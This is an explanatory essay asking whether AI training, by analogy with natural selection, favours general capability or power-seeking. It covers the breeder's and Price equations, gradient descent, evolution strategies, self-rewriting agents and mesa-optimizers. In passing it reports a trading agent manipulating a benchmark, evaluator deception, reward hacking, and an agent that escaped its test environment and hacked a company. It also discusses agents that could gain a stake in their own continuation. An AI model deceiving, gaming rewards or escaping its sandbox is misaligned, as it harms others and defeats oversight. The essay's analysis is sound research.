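# Selection Pressures on AI Systems: Does Training Favour General Capability or Power-Seeking?

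## What must be true for a process to select for a trait?

Selection pressures on AI systems are the features of training, testing, sale and use that make some models, or some behaviours within one model, more likely than others to survive into the next round of development. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where natural selection explains how traits such as eyes and long legs spread through populations without a designer. Several researchers have applied this explanation to AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) cites the concern, raised by Dan Hendrycks and others, that selection among AI systems could favour harmful traits.

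Arguments of this kind usually contain two claims. The *capability claim* is that training and deployment select for general cognitive ability. The *power-seeking claim* is that they select for systems that preserve themselves and gain resources or influence.

*General capability* is the ability to do well on many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. *Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep resources, options or influence beyond what the assigned task requires. For example, a coding agent is seeking power if its job needs one server but it rents ten more and keeps them afterwards. *Self-preservation* is acting to prevent one's own shutdown, replacement or modification. *Fitness* is how much a variant contributes to the next round of the selection process.

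Evidence that training favours general capability is not evidence that it favours power-seeking. Suppose that each model a company releases does better than the last on unfamiliar problems in mathematics, law and programming. That supports the capability claim but leaves open whether any of those models would resist a shutdown command, because the scores measure what a model can do, not what it uses the ability for. The inference also fails in the other direction. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Mutants that replicated faster took over the mixture. In the presence of a chemical that slowed copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Fast copying is not power-seeking, but the case shows that selection can favour whatever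 helps a thing multiply without producing any intelligence. Capable systems may seek power more often than weak ones, but that would need separate evidence.

### Where a model's traits come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, explains the machine-learning terms needed to apply the biology to AI. A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, often on narrower data. *Reinforcement learning* gives a model positive or negative feedback, called *reward*, on its outputs to make the favoured kind more likely. Reward can come from human judgements or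 from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Selecting for or against one trait can therefore change others.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

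1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour (variation).
2. Those differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce (fitness differences).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in the relevant respect (heritability).

Darwin's example of the wolves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells, shows the three conditions at work. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more pups, and the pups inherit their long legs. The process stops if any one condition is missing. If all the wolves have legs of the same length, none has an advantage. If the prey is so slow that every wolf eats well, leg length makes no difference to survival. And if long legs come only from good feeding in puppyhood, the next generation starts from the old average, however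 many short-legged wolves starved.

Lewontin's original wording of the third condition required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict because only the trait has to be. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. The philosopher Samir Okasha, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a trait can be both heritable and linked to having more offspring without the population changing. Long-legged wolves could have more pups on average, and their pups could be long-legged on average, but the population may not change if the wolves with the most pups are not the ones whose pups take after them.

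In Lewontin's view, any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that the variation need not be random, and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. AI development can therefore meet these conditions even though engineers make changes on purpose and choose the results. But he also concedes that when variation is already directed towards improvement, selection may explain less of the outcome and the engineers' skill more.

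*Culling* changes the mix of types in a population without any reproduction, as when a disease kills one type of organism faster than another. Godfrey-Smith largely accepts that this is only a part of evolution by natural selection. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and deletes nine has culled them, but whether anything evolves depends on what the remaining version contributes to a successor.

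Cognitive ability can meet all three conditions, at least in animals. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) reviews experiments in selective breeding. Researchers bred fruit flies for good or poor learning and obtained marked differences over 15 generations. Others bred guppies for large or small brains, and relative brain size differed by 9% between the lines after two generations. Cauchoix and Chaine treat the guppy result with caution because two generations are too few to separate inheritance from environmental effects.

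### How much of an advantage reaches the next generation

Heritability comes in degrees, and a short formula known as the breeder's equation shows why the degree matters:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the selected parents minus that of the whole population before selection. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on predictably to their offspring.

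If a population averages 100 on some trait and a breeder chooses parents that average 110, S is 10. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the next generation averages 103. The parents' other seven points came from advantages they didn't pass on, such as a good season or a lucky combination of genes that breaks up in reproduction. If heritability were zero, the offspring would average 100 however strictly the breeder selected.

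The equation can also be used to calculate heritability from an observed response to selection. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes a long-running Illinois experiment on corn. The plants averaged 4.78% oil in 1897, the 24 chosen as parents averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. Dividing the response of 0.32 by the differential of 0.42 gives a heritability of about 0.76. Breeders kept selecting for high oil content for more than a century, and the average rose from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004. Selection in wild populations is rarely this steady. Among Darwin's finches on the island of Daphne Major, its direction has reversed several times over the decades.

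The equation is an approximation. Walsh and Lynch derive it in *Short-term Changes in the Mean* by assuming that offspring values increase linearly with parental values. They warn that prediction becomes much harder after several generations, because selection changes the genetic variation it works on. For AI, the equation is mainly useful as a reminder to consider how much of a chosen model's advantage reappears in the next one.

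### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Walsh and Lynch also show that S equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. This result is closely related to the Price equation, which separates change due to selection from change in transmission. A covariance shows that two quantities vary together but not why they do.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. He illustrates this with a sorting toy. In a simplified version, marbles go through a filter with round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Only red marbles come out at the bottom, so there was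 selection of red marbles. But the selection was for roundness, because the filter sorts by shape. A round green marble would also have dropped through, and a square red one would have stuck.

A process can select for a trait whether or not its developer intended it to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes work by Shearer and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a trading agent to maximise profit. The agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other participants about market conditions. Training selected for manipulation because it raised profit. If the agent had also picked up a harmless habit of trading in round numbers, there would have been selection of the habit but not selection for it, because the habit did not raise profit.

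Power-seeking could spread in either way. It might itself bring more reward, sales or copies, which would be selection for it. Or it might accompany general capability and spread because capability is selected for, which biologists call a correlated response. To prevent the first, someone has to change what the process rewards, while for the second it may be enough to break the link between the two traits. Harris's model contains a clear example of selection for a trait, in this case deception. Evolution in the model favours both genuine capability and deceiving human evaluators, but only if deception adds to an AI's fitness beyond what capability adds. Harris suggests that using objective criteria for reproduction instead of human judgement could reduce the risk.

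Sober's paper was a reply to Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, who doubted that there could be any general laws about which traits selection favours, since being big is good for some creatures and bad for others. Sober answered that such laws must specify the environment, and that doing so removes the difficulty. Likewise, no one can test the claim that "selection favours power-seeking" in AI until it specifies both the process and the conditions.

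### Four levels at which selection could act on AI

At least four different processes could do the selecting, and each has its own variants, its own form of inheritance and its own selector.

| Level | What varies | What is passed on | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | A model's possible outputs, and the weight settings behind them | The adjusted weights | The training algorithm, guided by errors or reward |
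| Developers' choice among models | Versions of a model and the methods that made them | Reused weights, data, code and training methods | Developers, guided by tests |
| Market use | Finished products | Revenue, user feedback and features that rivals imitate | Customers, including other businesses |
| Self-copying | Copies and successors that AI systems make | Weights, code or a design that the parent system writes | Whoever or whatever controls the computing power that copies need |

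Weight updates fit the biological picture least well, since they usually change one model rather than a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that training can still count as selection over the abundant variation in a network's random starting weights, but adds that nothing in the procedure renews that variation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that many models are single entities that cannot generate variation by themselves. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because a model can produce many answers to one question, and some earn higher rewards than others.

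Choosing among models looks much more like breeding. Developers typically alternate between further training and tests until a model meets the desired specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likens the use of evaluations to choose among candidate models to differences in reproductive success in biology. But inheritance is looser than in animals. In distillation, for example, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", so traits can pass between models that share no weights.

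Customers choose among products, which include more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. People may buy it for its convenience and so keep in use a model whose other traits they never noticed, as in Sober's red marble example. Developers also collect user feedback and use it in updates, so customers can influence the model's weights too.

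AI systems can copy themselves without humans losing control. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, but people decide how much computing power each line of descendants receives, and that allotment is the system's fitness. Fitness does not necessarily rise over time, because a system can design worse successors. To prove that fitness converges on the highest reachable value, Harris has to assume that it has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The second assumption plays the same role as heritability in Lewontin's scheme.

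Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant form of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle inside the cell suppresses the normal kind and spreads at its expense, but any fungus that carries only the abnormal kind dies. The two pressures balance, and both kinds persist. Something similar could happen in AI development. If human raters prefer flattering answers, weight updates will favour flattery, but a developer whose tests penalise flattery will discard the versions that flatter most. How much flattery remains in the next model depends on the strength of each pressure and on what the developer carries over from the version it kept.

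## How closely does training resemble natural selection?

Selection could act on AI at four levels. Of these, weight updates look least like anything in biology, but they give a model most of its knowledge and habits. Developers usually make these updates by *gradient descent*, which reduces a model's errors in many small steps.

### Gradient descent step by step

Training needs a *loss function*, a formula that gives a high number when the model's outputs are bad. Developers choose it in advance. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

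1. Run the model on some training examples.
2. Calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the *gradient*, which shows how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly.
4. Change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The right answer for an input of 2 is 6, so the best value of w is 3. Let the loss be the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the model answers 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, which scales each step, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Training a large language model involves the same calculation for billions of weights at once.

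An evolutionary method could solve the same problem without calculating a slope. It would make copies of the model with random changes to w, giving values of, say, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. It would test all four, keep 1.5 because its loss of 9 is the lowest, and make new copies from that one.

Both methods move w towards 3, but gradient descent calculates which way to change a single model. The evolutionary method needs several variants, and because the mutations are random, it improves only by keeping the better ones. Developers also write the loss function that defines success in training, and they can change it. In nature, wolves succeed by surviving and raising pups, a standard that nobody wrote.

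### Where the mathematics agrees

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the difference between random and directed change can disappear on average. *Neuroevolution* trains neural networks by mutation and selection. In their version, the algorithm adds a small random number, with variance σ², to every weight of a network. If the loss falls or stays the same, the algorithm keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. β sets how strict the test is.

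Mutations are as likely to point uphill as downhill, but the test rejects more of the uphill ones, so the changes that remain point downhill on average. For very small mutations, the weights x follow the equation

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise

where ∇U is the gradient of the loss. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random jitter that cancels out over many runs. If the algorithm never accepts a mutation that raises the loss, the average path still follows the direction of the gradient, but the steps no longer get longer where the slope is steeper.

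The proof covers a very simplified form of evolution, with one network and no population, reproduction or competition. The match is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, although simulations by Whitelam and colleagues also found a match for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. More complicated evolutionary schemes, such as those that change a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

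A more general bridge is the *Price equation*, which describes how the average of a trait changes in any population:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is the value of the trait and θ̄ is its average. Relative fitness, w, is the factor by which a type's share of the population grows, scaled so that it averages 1. The covariance term is the change in θ̄ caused by fitter types becoming more common. The last term is the change caused by offspring differing from their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness.

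Suppose half of a population scores 100 on some trait and half scores 110, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance is 1, so selection alone raises the average from 105 to 106. If all offspring score half a point below their parents, the last term is −0.5 and the new average is 105.5.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula from this equation that covers both natural selection and most training algorithms:

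Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of fitness or performance with respect to each trait or weight. The metric, M, sets how far a given force moves each of them. The bias, b, includes momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into the next one, and ξ is noise. Frank gets from populations to single models by letting the members of the population become more and more alike. Then f approaches the gradient that a training algorithm calculates, and the formula describes updates to one set of weights.

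Evolution and training differ in where M comes from. In a biological population, M is the variation that happens to exist. If leg length does not vary among wolves, its entry in M is zero and selection cannot change it. In training, engineers choose M when they choose the algorithm, so training can make a useful change even if no existing variant has it.

Frank calls his formula a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation defines fitness as the growth in a type's share, so it holds whatever caused that growth, including luck. It therefore cannot show that training favours power-seeking. To test that, researchers would have to measure whether power-seeking behaviour correlates with lower loss or higher reward.

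### What selection acts on in machine learning

A wolf has to stay alive to reproduce, so natural selection favours many traits that help it survive. The same formula can describe how training changes a model, but an update alters the weights without any contest between the old version and a rival, and the loss does not depend on whether the old version continues to exist. Training would strengthen a tendency to resist modification only if that tendency lowered the loss or raised the reward, or came along with something that did.

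The researcher Eric Drexler (2025) centres *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* on this comparison. In machine learning, he argues, selection acts on parameters (the weights), architectures, training procedures and data according to whether they help a system do useful tasks. It does not act on whole systems that struggle to survive. Training can also build on the information in a poor intermediate state of a model, whereas a dead organism adds nothing to later generations.

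Drexler also doubts that AI systems have the kind of identity that a struggle for survival requires. A single product may start dozens of models for one brief task. Many copies of a deployed system can share weight updates from their combined experience, so knowledge persists even if no individual copy does. Research teams also adopt each other's inventions within months, whereas bats could never acquire bird wings.

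His conclusion is only about what happens by default, and he accepts that self-preserving behaviour could arise from reinforcement learning in an interactive environment, imitation of people in the training data, designs that maintain persistent goals, or economic pressure. He calls this *contingent agency* because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Drexler's argument to deny that language models deceive in the biological sense. A gene has an "interest" in a deception because its future frequency depends on the result. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such interest, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

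User feedback and reused data let a deployed model's behaviour affect its successors. Feedback also occurs within a single training run, because reward strengthens whatever internal processes produced it. The behavioral selection model of AI motives starts from this within-run feedback.

One of Boudry's readers replied that an AI does not need selfish drives to do harm, citing a 2026 incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that an AI is safe because it has no survival instinct. It does not refute Drexler, though, since an agent can break into a computer simply because that helps with its task.

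### Evolutionary search in practice

Drexler's description would not fit a process that selected whole systems, and some researchers already use evolutionary methods to train or redesign AI. These methods differ widely in what they select.

Evolution strategies apply random variation directly to a model's weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the algorithm makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, and scores their answers. It then moves the original weights towards noise that gave above-average scores and away from noise that gave below-average ones. Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies per round for far smaller networks.

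Despite the name, this is quite unlike a population of animals. The algorithm merges all 30 results into one model and starts again, so no copy survives the round or has offspring of its own.

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10.0% accuracy to 60.5%. With reinforcement learning, the same model reached 32.5% at best, using GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies are less prone to *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

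The advantage in accuracy may not be general. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the two methods on a different model and found similar accuracy on Countdown. But the methods had changed the model in very different ways:

| Result | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Countdown after training on it alone | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Size of the total weight change after four tasks in sequence | 173.00 | 1.84 |
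| Share of weights left almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Change on a general-knowledge test | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Change on a test of following instructions | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Moving the weights in many directions hardly affects the score, so selection does not correct random movement in those directions. The squared size of this movement is about α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the population size. This effect resembles genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies, which is also strongest in small populations.

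Researchers disagree about whether this drift is harmful. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports weight changes about 1,000 times larger than with GRPO, and attributes a steady loss of earlier skills to them. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that a small set of the larger changes accounted for the gains, that most of the others had little effect, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They think the earlier forgetting came from training too closely on a small set of examples.

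Ba and colleagues also found a difference in variety, which they measured by how often a model solves a problem at least once in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on easy mathematics problems, GRPO models did worse on both measures than the original models in 15 of 18 comparisons, even though GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy more than evolution strategies did. Models trained with evolution strategies improved on all three measures on average. So two methods can use the same kind of reward and reach similar scores, yet produce models with different traits. The average equivalence that Whitelam and colleagues proved is therefore a poor guide to traits that the reward does not measure.

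AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's (2025) coding agent for discovering algorithms, uses evolution at another point. Its population consists of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The mutations are informed guesses, so selection may explain less of the improvement than if they were random, as Godfrey-Smith noted of directed variation.

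This way of searching has spread quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced AlphaEvolve's general release to Google Cloud customers. But AlphaEvolve selects algorithms, so its success provides little evidence about which motives selection would produce in an AI.

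In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), selection does act on whole agents. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it use tools. The agent studies records of its test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its software to produce a new agent, while the language model's weights stay fixed. New agents enter an archive if they run and can still edit code, so in effect they must be able to reproduce. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents and those with many offspring are less likely to, but every agent keeps some chance.

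After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system also outperformed a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications and a version without an archive, in which each new agent descended from the latest one.

This comes much closer to Lewontin's three conditions than gradient descent does. But the agents cannot edit the rule for choosing parents, so they can only increase their number of offspring by doing better on the tests the researchers picked.

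Later systems change parts of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. Clade productivity is closer to biological fitness than an agent's own test score is. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite both the software that does the task and the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents developed aids such as lasting memory and performance records. What they learned about improving themselves in paper review and robotics carried over to grading mathematics.

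The main *Hyperagents* experiments kept the tests and the method for choosing parents fixed, but Zhang and colleagues also report preliminary work on letting agents modify how parents are chosen. If agents can do this, a change that made an agent's descendants more likely to be chosen as parents could spread without improving their performance on the task. Such a line of agents would have something like a stake in its own continuation, which ordinary weight updates do not provide.

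### The argument from human evolution

Even if training never rewards self-preservation or power-seeking, a trained system might still acquire goals of its own. The best-known argument for this uses humans as its example. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes evolution as an optimisation process that selected for reproductive success. It produced brains that pursue goals, but few people aim to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, comfort and friendship, which tended to help their ancestors reproduce. Contraception lets people satisfy some of these desires without having children.

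In the same way, gradient descent might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*. Its goal could be something that only correlated with low loss during training. We therefore cannot infer that a model lacks a motive just because the motive is absent from the loss function, though the argument does not show that the model's goal would involve power.

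Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the comparison matches the wrong processes. (The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not.) Evolution shaped adult human behaviour only indirectly, through a genome that sets up the brain's learning rules and reward systems. Each person then learns most of what they know and want within one lifetime. Evolution could not correct what a child learned to want when the child first tasted chocolate.

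Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and developers can test the result and train again. Pope therefore argues that training should be compared to learning within a lifetime. This greatly weakens the human example, because the gap between reproductive success and human desires arose across two separate processes, evolution and lifetime learning. But it does not show that training instils the intended goals, since people also learn things that their parents and teachers never meant to teach.

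Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI development, but thinks a modified version of the "sharp left turn" worry survives. Humans kept developing new ideas and technologies long after evolution had shaped their basic drives, and this led them into situations where those drives had effects that evolution had never tested. The same could happen with a future AI that kept learning without supervision after its developers had set its rewards.

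The strength of Pope's objection thus depends on when the learning happens. Current models already do some learning after training through *in-context learning*, adapting to a task from information in the prompt without any change to their weights. The objection is strongest for a model that answers from what training stored in its weights. It is weaker for an agent that works for weeks and acts on its own notes, because training shaped how the agent learns but not everything it has learned.

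## Do changing conditions favour general ability?

Animals rely on both inherited responses and learning, much as a model relies on both its weights and its prompt. Biologists have long argued that changing conditions favour learning. Godfrey-Smith defends a broader view, the *environmental complexity thesis*, that the function of cognition in general is to help animals deal with complexity in their surroundings. If something similar is true of AI, varied training should favour adaptable systems, as the capability claim predicts.

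### When learning beats a fixed response

Variable surroundings favour cognition only if an animal can find reliable cues to the current conditions, according to the theory that Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012) review in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, including work by Benjamin Kerr and Marcus Feldman. If conditions are so erratic that better cognition would not help, selection should work against it, because brains use a lot of energy. The underlying principle, which Eliassen (2009) traces to the biologist David Stephens and others, is that information is worth acquiring only if it changes behaviour in ways that raise fitness.

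A small model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose that each animal is born in a patch of land where only one of two berries, red or blue, is safe to eat. Red is safe in a share p of the patches. An animal with an inborn preference for red is right with probability p, and one with an inborn preference for blue is right with probability 1 − p. A learner has no inborn preference. It follows a cue, such as smell, that is right with probability r whichever berry is safe, and it pays a cost c in time and energy. Learning wins when

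r − c > max(p, 1 − p)

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the learner's score is 0.8. That beats the inborn preference for red if p = 0.7 but not if p = 0.9. In the second case the cue is right exactly as often as the inborn preference, so the cost decides the matter. A poorer cue shrinks the range in which learning pays:

| Share of patches where red is safe (p) | Best fixed response | Learner with a good cue (r = 0.9) | Learner with a poor cue (r = 0.75) |
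|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The speed of change matters too, because information goes out of date. Suppose that with probability s the safe berry switches after the animal has learned which one it is but before it eats. Then the learner is right with probability r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s. For r = 0.9 and s = 0.3 this is 0.66, and the deduction of 0.1 for learning lowers the score to 0.56. At s = 0.5 following the cue is no better than guessing. Learning therefore does best when conditions differ between lifetimes but stay the same within each one.

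The winning animal in this model isn't generally capable, because it only learns which berry to eat. Real animals can be nearly as specialised. In *prepared learning*, a species learns some associations much more easily than others. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives the example of rats, which readily connect an upset stomach with something they tasted but not with a light or a sound. In nature, food is much more likely than a light to cause sickness. For selection to favour general ability, the *kinds* of problem must vary as well as the answers, so that narrow rules for learning also fail.

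### Tests with flies, birds and simulated animals

*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment on the evolution of learning in fruit flies. For dozens of generations, the researchers paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour (Versace and Vallortigara, *Origins of Knowledge*, 2015). If odour reliably predicts the bad taste, flies that learn well from odours should leave more offspring, and likewise for colour. The results supported the hypothesis that an association's reliability over a population's history shapes what its members can learn. This is good evidence for the role of r in the berry model. It is also evidence that selection for learning can produce a specialist, because the flies became better prepared to learn particular associations.

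Experiments like this are rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that theorists agree the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to the evolution of learning, but that this is hard to test directly. Comparisons between species rely on assumptions about a past that is often unknowable, and in many groups of animals researchers cannot easily control how conditions change.

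An experiment on temperature suggests that predictability matters for other kinds of adaptation as well. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations. Three lived at a constant 27°C, three on a regular daily cycle between 21°C and 33°C, and three in the same range of temperatures but in an order reshuffled every week. To isolate genetic changes, the researchers reared flies from every population under identical conditions for two generations before testing them. Flies from the regular cycle had evolved better survival, while flies from the shuffled regime laid fewer eggs. Vinton and colleagues argue that this challenges the view that variation always selects for greater *plasticity*, the ability of one genotype to respond differently to different conditions. But the experiment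 did not measure learning.

Evidence from wild animals covers far more species but leaves cause and effect less certain. For *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016), Sayol, Maspons and colleagues measured brain volume in the skulls of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species. They used satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied in each species' range over 15 years. Among birds that stay in one region all year, species in more variable places had larger brains for their body size. The relationship held for both seasonal and year-to-year variation.

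But the relationship was weak overall. Environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the variation in brain size, while body size accounted for most of the rest. The figure was much higher in some groups, at 19% for woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% for owls. The relationship did not hold in Galliformes, the order that includes grouse and pheasants. Sayol and colleagues suggest that these birds may survive seasonal climates through specialised adaptations, such as a slow metabolism and a diet of conifer needles, which are available all year. If so, variable conditions do not always favour intelligence, because a fixed response can sometimes work in every season.

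Sayol and colleagues also cannot tell whether birds evolved larger brains after moving into seasonal regions or whether birds that already had large brains were the ones able to settle there. Their reconstructions of the family tree fit the first explanation but do not rule out the second.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher sets the conditions and can watch every generation. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), Kozielska and Weissing simulated a population of 1,000 animals. Each animal inherits a neural network of ten nodes that predicts the quality of food from a cue such as colour. It lives for 500 time steps. It can spend some of them learning, by sampling food and adjusting four connections in its network, and it spends the rest choosing food from five items at a time. Animals that gather more energy have more offspring.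 Learning leaves less time for eating, which corresponds to c in the berry model.

Kozielska and Weissing changed which cue marked the best food every 1, 10 or 100 generations. With small shifts every 100 generations, animals that could not learn chose food practically as well as learners did, and they gathered more energy because they spent no time learning. With large shifts every generation, non-learners did no better than random choice, which captures about 41% of the value of the best item available. When the length of the learning period could evolve, it settled at a median of about 17 steps if the cue changed every generation, but fell to zero if changes were small and rare.

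Two further results fit the theory. Animals with a lifespan of only 50 steps evolved learning less often, since each step of learning takes up 2% of such a short life. Learning also evolved less readily when only a narrow range of cues indicated good food, even though mistakes were more harmful in that case. Kozielska and Weissing suggest this is because most of the samples were nearly worthless food and gave little information about where the good food was.

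The simulation covers only part of the theory. Conditions never changed within an animal's lifetime, so the simulation could not show learning failing when change is too fast. Learning can also fail to evolve even when conditions favour it, because in a population of random networks it brings no benefit at first and can disappear before it becomes useful. To prevent this, Kozielska and Weissing fixed the learning period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations.

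### The same trade-off in transformers

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested whether the biological principles also predict how AI models learn. They compare the weights of a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to a genotype, and its prompt to a cue from the environment. Water fleas, for instance, grow a protective helmet and a tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators, and save the energy if they don't. Their genotype stays the same either way, just as a model's weights stay the same during *in-context learning*, when it learns from its prompt. The alternative is *in-weights learning*, in which training stores the solution in the weights.

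Ku and colleagues used small four-layer transformers and two tasks. In each task, they could vary how stable the environment was and how reliable the cues were.

In the *sinusoid* task, the model receives ten points from a wave of the form y = A sin(x + φ) and predicts the height of the wave at another point. The amplitude A and the phase φ change between training steps according to

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

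where θ stands for the two values together and θ̃ is a new random draw. If α is 1, the wave never changes, and the model could simply memorise it. If α is 0, every step brings an unrelated wave. Ku and colleagues made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the heights in the prompt.

The other task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The model has to label an image of a character, and the prompt includes two labelled images, one of which shows the same character. The model can therefore copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. Ku and colleagues varied stability by changing the probability that each character keeps its label from one step to the next, and cue reliability by changing the probability that a label in the prompt is correct.

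After training, they tested the models on prompts that conflicted with the current training task, so that the prompt implied one answer and the weights another. They measured how far the model's output was from each and calculated a preference score:

S = E(weights) / [E(prompt) + E(weights)]

Here E(prompt) is the output's error relative to the answer the prompt implies, and E(weights) is its error relative to the answer training would have stored. If E(prompt) is 0.1 and E(weights) is 0.9, S is 0.9, which indicates strong reliance on the prompt. A score near 0 indicates reliance on the weights.

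The results largely matched the biology. As the environment became fully stable, the models shifted towards in-weights learning, and in the sinusoid task the shift was almost complete. In volatile environments with reliable cues, they relied on the prompt. (One run-in heading in the paper reads "Stable environments favor ICL", meaning in-context learning. This is a misprint, since the paragraph under it and the abstract both report the opposite.)

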